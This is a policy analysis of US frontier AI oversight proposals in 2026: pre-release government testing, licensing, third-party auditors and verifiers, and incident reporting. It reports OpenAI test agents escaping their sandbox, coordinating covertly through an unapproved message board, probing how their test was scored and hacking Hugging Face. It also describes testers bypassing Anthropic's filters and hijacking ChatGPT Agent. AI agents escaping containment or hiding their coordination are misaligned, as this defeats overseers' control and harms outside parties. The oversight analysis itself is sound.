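Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, sets up voluntary government access to frontier models for up to 30 days. It followed the arrival of models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had identified thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An early, unsigned draft of the order would have made the review mandatory.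 A May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with officials. The partners are meant to include operators of critical infrastructure, who could then fix their systems before attackers get the same model. Because the benchmark measures only cyber abilities, a model that was very good at biology but mediocre at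 hacking would not be covered.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Agencies therefore can't use the order as authority for a licensing system, but Congress could still create one. The law firm King & Spalding thinks the executive branch may still impose some form of review before launch.

Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that participation could also become close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refused would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Outsiders can't easily check this because the administration finalized the framework in August without describing its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and still had not published it by September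 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Five Democratic senators complained in August that federal handling of new Anthropic and OpenAI models was unpredictable and the standards opaque, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

Governments have good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret, since developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. They have much weaker reasons to hide the rest of the framework, such as who may see a model and what happens after a bad result.

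### Warner's mandatory access

Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require companies to give the government access to frontier models before release, but leave the release decision to the companies. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists it as S. 5061, an introduced bill. Under the text in the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a provider would give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center a frontier model's weights, and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The NSA would share guidance based on its tests, but the provider would not have to follow it.

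NIST would play a supporting role, hosting a board that works out which abilities make a model dangerous and keeping a registry of publicly available frontier models. It would lead a testing process under Sen. Mark Warner's separate SAFE AI Act, but that bill targets abusive sexual images rather than catastrophic risk, according to his office.

The most useful idea in the Secure AI Development Act may be its test-bed, where operators of critical infrastructure and their software suppliers could try an unreleased model against their own systems. A water utility can't learn from a general hacking score whether its control software is exposed.

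Requiring developers to hand over weights is riskier. The NSA would hold copies of every American frontier model, so a spy could steal them all from one place instead of breaking into each company. Testers can do most of their work through an interface the developer runs, so Congress could require full access without requiring a copy.

The penalty is at least $100,000 a day, with no stated maximum. A violator could avoid enforcement only by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access within seven days of notice, which would cost a large company far more than the minimum fine.

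Warner wanted Congress to act before the end of 2026. He told Reuters that British safety protocols could be a template (*'I'm not a doomer'*). By October 1, a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill of his in the Senate (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

### Testing with the power to block

The American AI Security Act, which Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, goes further than Warner's bill. Developers would give the NSA access to covered models before release and again after substantial modifications, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. Reviewers would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They would have 30 days to finish the review and could extend it by another 30, according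 to MeriTalk.

Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. This would mainly let the NSA demand changes, but it could amount to a veto if the NSA asked a developer to remove a dangerous ability and the developer could not do so.

If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This would protect companies from an agency that stalls, but the NSA would lose its power to hold back a release when it was overloaded or when a model was unusual enough to need more study. Congress could reduce the problem by pausing the deadline whenever a developer was slow to answer questions, and by letting a judge grant one more extension for a specific concern.

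In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill that would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. Developers would also have a "duty of care" to prevent catastrophic risks, and the commerce secretary could ask for proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products (Reuters, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). The bill would also have stopped states from enforcing some of their own AI laws.

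The negotiators never published a text. They disagreed about who should run the tests, and Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. The talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In November, Cruz said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

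Who has to go to court is an important detail in any such bill. If an agency can block a model on its own authority, the company has to sue, and the model stays off the market in the meantime. Under Anthropic's private draft, according to Baker Botts, only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. This guards against arbitrary decisions by officials, but a ruling comes too late if the developer has already published the weights. A compromise would let the agency impose a short hold, perhaps two weeks, while a judge considers the case.

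The next Senate draft may emphasize testing more. Sen. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee and its likely next chair, released a framework in October. It calls for continuous testing by government and independent experts, and for audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

### What became of licensing

Licensing had its strongest support in 2023. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to take the license away. In September, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the senators who led that subcommittee, proposed an independent body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. The license would require a company to test its models before release, manage risks and report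 incidents. The proposal was a one-page framework and never became law. But in May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, introduced in December 2024 by a bipartisan group led by Sen. Mitt Romney, would have given the government a veto instead of requiring a license. The bill (text on AGORA) would have created a review office in the Commerce Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The office would design a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and the developer would run it. The office would then review the results, comparing what a person could do with the model to what the same person could do without it.

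The office could conduct a review of up to 90 days and prohibit deployment if the developer had not done enough to reduce the risks. It would have to explain a refusal, and the developer could ask for a second review, also of up to 90 days. A company that was wrongly refused could lose about six months. The bill lapsed 15 days after its introduction, when that Congress ended, and Romney left the Senate.

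Hawley and Blumenthal made another proposal in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing program within 90 days of enactment and would fine developers who didn't comply at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Developers would have to take part in the program and provide material for the tests before releasing a model, but the bill does not say that the model has to pass.

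The department would also have to draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight, according to Biometric Update. This could bring licensing back later. MIRI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, supports the bill for this reason in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. It says the bill would not prevent superintelligence by itself but would build the government's ability to assess models.

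The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and was still there a year later. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the bill's sponsors were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI legislation.

Between 2023 and June 2026, federal proposals mostly moved from licensing toward voluntary testing. Serious negotiation over the power to block a model resumed only after the Hugging Face breach in July.

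| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Strength | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal framework, 2023 | Outline; never enacted | License | An independent body would license developers |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | Lapsed in January 2025 | Testing with a veto | Up to 90 days for Commerce to review a model |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | In committee | Mandatory testing without a veto | Energy Department program; release depends on taking part |
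| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | In effect | Voluntary access | Up to 30 days, before trusted partners get the model |
| Secure AI Development Act, 2026 | Introduced | Mandatory testing without a veto | NSA gets the weights at least 21 days before release |
| Senate negotiators' draft, 2026 | Unpublished; talks stalled | Testing with a veto | Government could block a model; company could go to court |
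| American AI Security Act, 2026 | In committee | Testing with a limited veto | NSA has 30 days, plus a possible 30; release allowed if it is late |

### What government testers do now

The main government testers of frontier AI are CAISI, which is part of NIST, and Britain's AISI. Neither can force a company to hand over a model or block its release. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025.

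In late 2024, the British and American institutes published joint reports on the abilities of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. Testers asked the models questions with known answers, gave them software tools to attempt whole tasks, and had experts probe them in conversation. They also tested older models to see how much each new release added. On the Cybench hacking challenges, o1 solved 45 percent and the best older model solved 35 percent. The institutes cautioned that their time and resources had been limited. Both reports came out weeks after the models were released, too late to influence public debate beforehand.

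The two institutes had more access in later tests. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given them versions of its models with none, some and all of their safeguards, as well as prototypes of new filters and the scores those filters assigned to messages. The testers found a general method of getting past the filters, and Anthropic redesigned the filters' structure because blocking only that method would have left similar attacks possible.

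OpenAI described a similar case the same month. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and kept testing it after its launch in July. CAISI found two security flaws that OpenAI's engineers at first thought attackers could not use, and combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

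Both accounts come from companies with a reason to show that voluntary testing works. Even so, they suggest that government testers are most useful when they find problems the developer can fix, which takes time and inside information. If a law let the same testers block a release, companies might be less willing to point them toward weaknesses, so the law would need clear rules on what developers must provide.

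Government testing bodies vary widely in funding and staff. In 2025, the UK's AISI had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. Congress allowed AISI's American counterpart up to $10 million for 2024.

### Drugs and aircraft

Supporters of licensing often point out that nobody can sell a new drug or airliner without government approval. Drugs and aviation show that a large, innovative industry can operate under a government veto.

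In the United States, a drug company runs its own trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results. The 2024 Senate bill divided the work the same way. Before human trials, a company also files its plan with the FDA and can begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The American AI Security Act has a similar default, but for public release. The FDA uses its default for small trials with volunteers, and a drug cannot go on sale just because the agency missed a deadline.

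The analogy to drug approval is weakest on evidence. A drug does roughly the same thing in next year's patients as it did in the trial, but a frontier model does thousands of different things, and some of its users will try to misuse it. Reviewers would have no settled test to apply. Many models also stay at the frontier for less than ten months, the FDA's goal for a standard review.

In one respect, the case for requiring approval is stronger for AI than for drugs. Most of a drug's risks fall on patients who chose to take it, so a warning label helps, but warning a model's customers would do little to protect other people the model could harm.

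Aircraft approval shows the danger of a reviewer depending on the company it reviews. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing made the 737 MAX's automatic flight control software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't know. Two MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The planes had government approval, and airlines and passengers relied on it. A license for a frontier model could create the same false confidence if government reviewers understood the model less well than its developer did.

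### Delay, capture, staffing and internal use

Developers object most to the delay. If open-weight models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones, a 60-day review would use up a quarter to a half of that lead. It would also keep a better security tool from the people who defend networks, though giving them early access, as the executive order does, reduces that loss. A review can add less than its full length to the schedule, because the government can test while the developer finishes its own checks. Certainty matters more than length, since a company can plan around a fixed 30 days much more easily than around a review with no end date.

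A second worry is that large companies would benefit from rules that keep out smaller ones, as critics said of Altman's 2023 proposal. OpenAI could afford a license that a startup might not be able to. High thresholds would address much of this concern, as long as lawmakers raise them when smaller developers start to cross them.

Officials could also abuse the power. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that even the voluntary order could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The concern is realistic, because the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk shortly before Mythos came out. The label bars defense contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and Anthropic sued. The best protection is a public law that lets officials refuse a release only for a narrow list of dangers, requires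 written reasons for each refusal and allows a quick appeal to a court. Such a law would protect companies better than a secret voluntary framework.

The shortage of qualified testers is harder to solve. Gottheimer argues that private testing groups can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. The government also has trouble hiring testers, because AI companies pay far more for the same skills. The 2024 bill would have let its review office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules.

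The number of review teams needed may be manageable. Kumar and Manning's moving threshold would cover up to about 16 models a year in the median forecast. At 30 days each, reviewing them would take 480 days, which two teams could handle. If each model also had three substantial modifications that needed review, the total would rise to 1,920 days, or six teams. Developers could pay for the teams. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund FDA reviewers, and reviews have become much faster. The fee for a typical new drug application is now more than $4 million, which would be small for a company that spends billions on AI. The agency should receive the fee regardless of the result, so that testers have no financial reason to approve a model.

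Many safety advocates worry that most of these reviews would come too late. Warner's deadline counts back from a model's commercial release, the 2024 bill applied when a model left its developer's custody, and the executive order's 30 days come before a developer shares a model with partners. None of these reviews would have had to begin before the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked the Senate for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

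Developers reasonably object that a 30-day wait before each internal use would stop research, because a new model changes from week to week and many teams use early versions. Government access to unfinished models would also create more chances for theft. A license to train would avoid the repeated waits, but regulators would have to decide whether to grant it before there was a model to test, based on the developer's security and plans.

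A better approach would copy how the FDA handles early clinical trials. A developer would notify the government before first giving a new frontier model access to the internet or to the developer's own research systems. The notice would describe the developer's containment and monitoring, and the developer could proceed after a short period unless the government objected. The government would still review the finished model before public release.

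## Outside audits and licensed verifiers

Government testing bodies are small, so several laws and bills assign part of the checking to private organizations. Some of these organizations would check compliance, meaning whether a developer followed its own safety framework. Others would judge adequacy, meaning whether the framework is good enough.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that testers will spend 100 hours trying to get weapons advice out of a model before its release. An auditor checking compliance would read the logs, count 104 hours and pass the company. A reviewer judging adequacy would ask whether 100 hours of work by those testers would find what a determined attacker could find in a month. Someone with no background in AI can do much of the compliance work, but judging adequacy takes technical skill and is limited by the gaps in testing methods.

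### Audits of compliance

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026, and the audit requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year must hire an independent third party to audit it every year. Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

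Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) accurately describes the audit as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. But the developer still writes the framework it is audited against, and a vague framework makes the audit easier to pass.

Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act, the July bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, requires an annual audit of whether each large developer has followed its framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who know frontier model safety. Its report has to describe any material departure from the framework, the company's reasons, and whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary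 and a redacted copy of the report.

The auditor gets access to unredacted records, staff and systems, but the developer can require it to read documents on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. Some of these limits are sensible, given what a stolen file could reveal. However, an auditor without notes would have trouble defending a finding that the developer disputes.

Even with these limits, a compliance audit would be useful. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping promised safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, it could rely only on published documents. An auditor could have examined what OpenAI actually did, although the framework's ambiguous wording would still have been a problem.

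### How a verifier would win and lose a license

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act addresses adequacy only for very large developers, of which there are probably about five. Each would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

An applicant first submits a plan listing the benchmarks and methods it would use, how it would recommend fixes and check that the developer made them, the subcontractors it would hire, and its staff's qualifications. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find every element of the plan "adequate to ensure" that the models the applicant assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. Nobody could pass a strict reading of this test, because there is no agreed way to measure loss of control. The Under Secretary would have to read it loosely, and expert panels could advise on how much leeway to allow.

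A developer's duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement", so the duty never starts if no applicant qualifies.

The applicant would also have to prove its independence from the AI industry. It would report its funding sources and revenue, and audit its own staff and leadership for conflicts of interest. This requirement is awkward because a verifier's fees would come from a handful of AI companies. The bill leaves the Under Secretary to work out how a verifier that relies on those fees can be independent. Section 5 also doesn't repeat section 4's ban on fees that depend on the result. The Under Secretary could add one by regulation, but it would be simpler for Congress to copy the ban into section 5.

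Once licensed and hired, the verifier has continuing access to unredacted material, staff and systems. Its work also covers models the developer uses only internally. The developer can impose security rules, but they must be "narrowly tailored". The verifier has to describe any serious limit on its access in its report, so a company that withholds an important file can expect the government to learn about it.

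The verifier decides how often to report, with six months as the longest allowed gap. Each report goes to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, which makes it harder for the company to bargain over the findings. If a report arrived on March 1, the next month would look like this:

- By March 15, the developer tells the verifier what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations.
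- By March 22, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
- By March 31, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings, including that opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the original report.

If new information shows that an earlier finding no longer holds, the verifier has seven days to send a supplemental report. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident or to see whether another assessor reaches the same result.

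A verifier that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can consider an emergency order. The 72 hours start when the verifier reaches that conclusion, so one that is reluctant to upset its client could delay the referral by continuing to study the problem. It would be better to start them when the verifier knows enough to form a reasonable belief, as the bill does for developers reporting incidents.

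The Under Secretary must revoke a license if the verifier's plan was misleading, if the verifier lost its independence, or if models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards. In the last case, the verifier keeps its license if it had found the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

This exception would probably have a strong effect on verifiers' behavior, because a long list of criticisms protects them. That should partly offset their wish to please the client. But verifiers may protect themselves by listing every minor flaw, and officials may then overlook the serious ones.

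The threat of revocation works only if someone notices the failure. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July bill creates the Under Secretary's position with little more than a definition. The June draft had authorized $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts. An office without skilled staff would have to take the verifiers' word for most things.

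Revocation is also nearly the only sanction a verifier would face. Fathom's proposed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits unless a victim showed willful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence, though Fathom calls them "accountable for real-world outcomes". A verifier that followed the rules can't be guilty of willful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, because no small nonprofit could risk being sued over a trillion-dollar disaster, but section 4's auditors get no immunity even though their job is easier.

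Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is more enthusiastic. In an endorsement carried by Capitol Releases, she said the bill's "strong auditing provisions should inspire confidence", though she still wanted some improvements to the text.

### Lighter versions

The idea of licensed private verifiers came to Congress from California. State Sen. Jerry McNerney's SB 813, introduced in 2025 with Fathom's backing, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification was voluntary, but as first drafted, the bill gave certified developers a defense against lawsuits for injuries their models caused. The FRONTIER Act makes verification compulsory for the largest developers and gives the legal protection to the verifier. Protecting the verifier instead of the developer is an improvement, because developers that could get legal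 protection through certification would have a strong incentive to choose the most lenient certifier.

AB 1405, a 2025 California bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would set up a public register of AI auditors, a way to report their misconduct, and rules on their independence. It would not require any developer to have an audit. A register alone can't make AI safer, but it would help regulators and customers find out who is qualified, which they have no easy way to do now.

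Signatories of the voluntary White House Accord promise to have an external auditor and a board committee, but nothing stops them from replacing an auditor whose findings they dislike.

In September 2026, two weeks before the Accord, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can notice a problem weeks before a report is due and see models the company hasn't released.

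The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used the same method since the late 1970s. It keeps resident inspectors at every operating American nuclear power plant and normally reassigns them within seven years so that they don't get too close to the staff. The commission recovers most of its costs from the industry, but the inspectors work for the commission. An embedded AI evaluator is in a weaker position because the company that invited them can end the arrangement. The pledges will be much more useful if evaluators can publish their findings without the company's approval.

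| Scheme | Status in early December 2026 | What the outsider does | Who must take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 | Checks compliance | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4 | Bill | Checks compliance | Large developers |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5 | Bill | Judges adequacy | Very large developers |
| California SB 813 | Introduced in 2025 | Certifies developers | Nobody; certification brings legal protection |
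| California AB 1405 | Introduced in 2025 | Joins a register and follows conduct rules | AI auditors |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Audits safety | Nobody is legally bound |
| Embedded evaluators | Company pledges | Observes from inside | Nobody; Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered |

### When the company pays its auditor

Under both Illinois law and the July bill, the developer chooses and pays the outside auditor or verifier. Financial auditing works the same way, and its record is mixed.

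In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a public board to inspect auditors, barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made the lead partner change every five years. Even under these rules, the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, though they deliberately pick risky ones.

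Credit rating agencies are a clearer warning, because bond issuers pay for their own ratings. According to the official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis, 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Poor models of the housing market explain part of this, so the conflict of interest can't explain all of it.

Evidence from credit ratings suggests that competition between verifiers can make their methods worse, though Fathom expects it to improve them. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. Competitors can win business by being lenient when the customer is also the one under review.

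The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants that needed pollution audits. Ordinarily a plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year they also paid more for accurate work. Auditors in this group were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

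The changes were made together, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment alone. A second inspector can check whether a pollution reading is right, but two honest experts could disagree about a frontier model. Rechecking would therefore be harder for AI, and the gain might be smaller.

AI verifiers would also depend on their clients far more than Andersen did. Enron's fees were less than 1 percent of Andersen's revenue. If five verifiers each had one of the five largest developers as their only client, losing that client could close the firm. Section 5 puts no limit on how often a developer can switch verifiers.

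The strongest argument on the other side is that verifiers would be careful in order to protect their reputations. One that approved a disastrous model would not get another client, much as Arthur Andersen fell apart after Enron. But the rating agencies survived the 2008 financial crisis, partly because investors and regulators had few alternatives to them. There would also be few verifiers for frontier AI, at least at first.

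### Having the government choose

Rep. Lori Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would have the government assign evaluators. She has not yet published the legal text, which will need to specify who pays, how long an assignment lasts and whether a developer can object to its assigned evaluator.

Congress nearly adopted a similar system for credit ratings. In May 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Sen. Al Franken under which a board would assign rating agencies to new complex securities. The final law required a study instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the system. The rating agencies had argued that assignment would remove their reason to do better work than their rivals.

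That objection also applies to AI, and there are others. An assigned evaluator might lack the right expertise, and each new one would have to learn a developer's systems from scratch. An administration could also assign hostile evaluators to a company it disliked, which is a real concern after the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic.

Assigning licensed verifiers to developers by lottery would solve most of the last problem, because officials would not choose which verifier each developer gets. Each assignment could last about three years, long enough for the verifier to learn the developer's systems, and developers could pay into a common fund that pays the verifiers. The license would have to guarantee competence, so the Under Secretary's initial judgment would matter more. Based on the evidence from Gujarat and the ratings industry, this arrangement seems clearly better than letting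 each developer choose its verifier.

Compliance audits need less protection, because the auditor compares documents with conduct and a second auditor can repeat the work. Letting companies choose among qualified auditors seems acceptable for these audits, as long as a regulator rechecks some of the results.

The July bill's other remedies are weaker. Funding disclosure would show the Under Secretary how much a verifier depends on each client, but knowing who paid the rating agencies did not protect investors.

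The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, report every year on the verifier market. The GAO would count the licensed verifiers, compare their capacity with demand, look for threats to their independence and recommend changes. It takes no money from AI companies, so its view would be useful, but it can't act on what it finds. The first report would come too early to show much, because it is due a year after enactment and the licensing rules alone could take half that time.

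Trahan's revision would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. An auditor could measure how much of a company's research is done by AI systems if companies kept comparable records. Judging whether that amount is dangerous would be much harder.

### Who could do the work

Nobody holds a federal license, since the bill hasn't passed. It would be easier to find firms to do compliance audits, because accounting and certification firms already check whether companies follow their own procedures. Anthropic, for example, obtained a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, in January 2025.

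Far fewer bodies could judge adequacy. METR, a nonprofit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research tests for deception, SecureBio for biological risks and Irregular for hacking. The total is probably nearer ten than fifty, and most specialize in one kind of danger. The FRONTIER Act would allow for this by letting a verifier subcontract parts of an assessment while staying responsible for all of it. Five very large developers would need at least ten reports a year between them, which could be hard to supply because the same few experts also do the research that the tests rely on.

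Outside auditors' access so far has depended on what each company offers. For its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR had the model for about four weeks before release and could read its reasoning. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through the routes it studied, but its confidence relied partly on OpenAI's answers, which it could not check. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before METR published it.

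Two months later, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 model posed very little risk of sabotage. METR agreed with the conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. The review was closer to judging whether the argument was adequate than to reporting a test score, and readers could see where METR and Anthropic disagreed, although Anthropic had chosen both the reviewer and the question.

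In August 2026, METR published a brief investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Outside reviewers can evidently establish detailed facts when a company lets them in. But this review came after the damage was done, when OpenAI had strong reasons to cooperate.

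METR has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. Not taking payment makes it more independent than a commercial verifier would be, and METR's example shows that donors can support some of this work. Donors probably can't support all of it, and a nonprofit without a contract has no right to access a company's next model.

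*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by AVERI's founder Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance, from short checks of particular systems to continuous verification that could withstand a company's attempts to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the lowest level as the baseline for frontier developers now. Section 5's six-monthly reports, unredacted access and supplemental warnings would require much more than that from verifiers within about a year of the first license.

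## Incident reports and orders to stop a model

Auditors and verifiers issue scheduled reports up to a year apart. Some events need attention sooner, so most frontier AI texts require developers to report serious incidents within days. Several would also let the government order a developer to slow down or stop.

Stopping a model by official order takes several steps. Someone must notice an event and trace it to a particular model. The developer must decide that the law counts it as an incident and report it. An official must then read the report, judge that the danger continues and issue an order, and someone must check that the developer obeyed. In the best-documented case so far, the delay came at the start of this process.

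### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, two of OpenAI's most advanced models got out of their sandbox during an internal test and hacked into Hugging Face on their own, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*. The test had prompted them to find advanced ways of breaking into computers. OpenAI had not yet released at least one of the two models.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not conclude until July 20, a week after the attack ended, that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out. It then moved to contain them and told the public the next day.

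METR found that the supposedly isolated agents had traded messages on an unapproved board. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Legal definitions that depend on a model's goals are hard to apply to this behavior, because the agents were arguably pursuing the goal OpenAI had set them, by means it had not intended.

### Which events developers must report

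| Text | Status in early December 2026 | What the developer reports | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Weight theft or loss of control that kills or injures someone; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | 15 days | State Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | Largely the same as California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
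| EU Code, safety chapter | Voluntary code under a binding law | Serious incidents, including cyberattacks and leaked weights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | Attempts to evade control; weight theft; dangerous capabilities; near misses | 7 days, or sooner if the danger is imminent or continuing | Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Bill | Weight theft; loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
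| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Interference with shutdown; concealment; loss of control; unintended conduct that causes major harm | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Summary only | Adds near misses and incidents the developer should have known about | Awaits legal text | Awaits legal text |

California's law was in force when the Hugging Face break-in happened, but it probably did not clearly require a report. Developers must report weight theft and loss of control only if they cause death or bodily injury, and the break-in injured nobody. The law also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California could argue that the secret message board qualified, because OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking,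 not evasion of its own controls. OpenAI could answer that the agents never deceived anyone at the company. Reports to the state are confidential, so a report would not necessarily have become public.

The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same four categories but drops the injury condition from two of them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of its four triggers require no harm and that the sponsors cut the deadline from 15 days in their June draft to 72 hours. Only the deception trigger exempts testing, so the break-in would probably have counted as a loss of control, though the bill doesn't define that phrase.

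The 72 hours would have started when OpenAI had facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. If that was July 20, the report would have been due on July 23. A developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must report it to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. California has a similar 24-hour rule.

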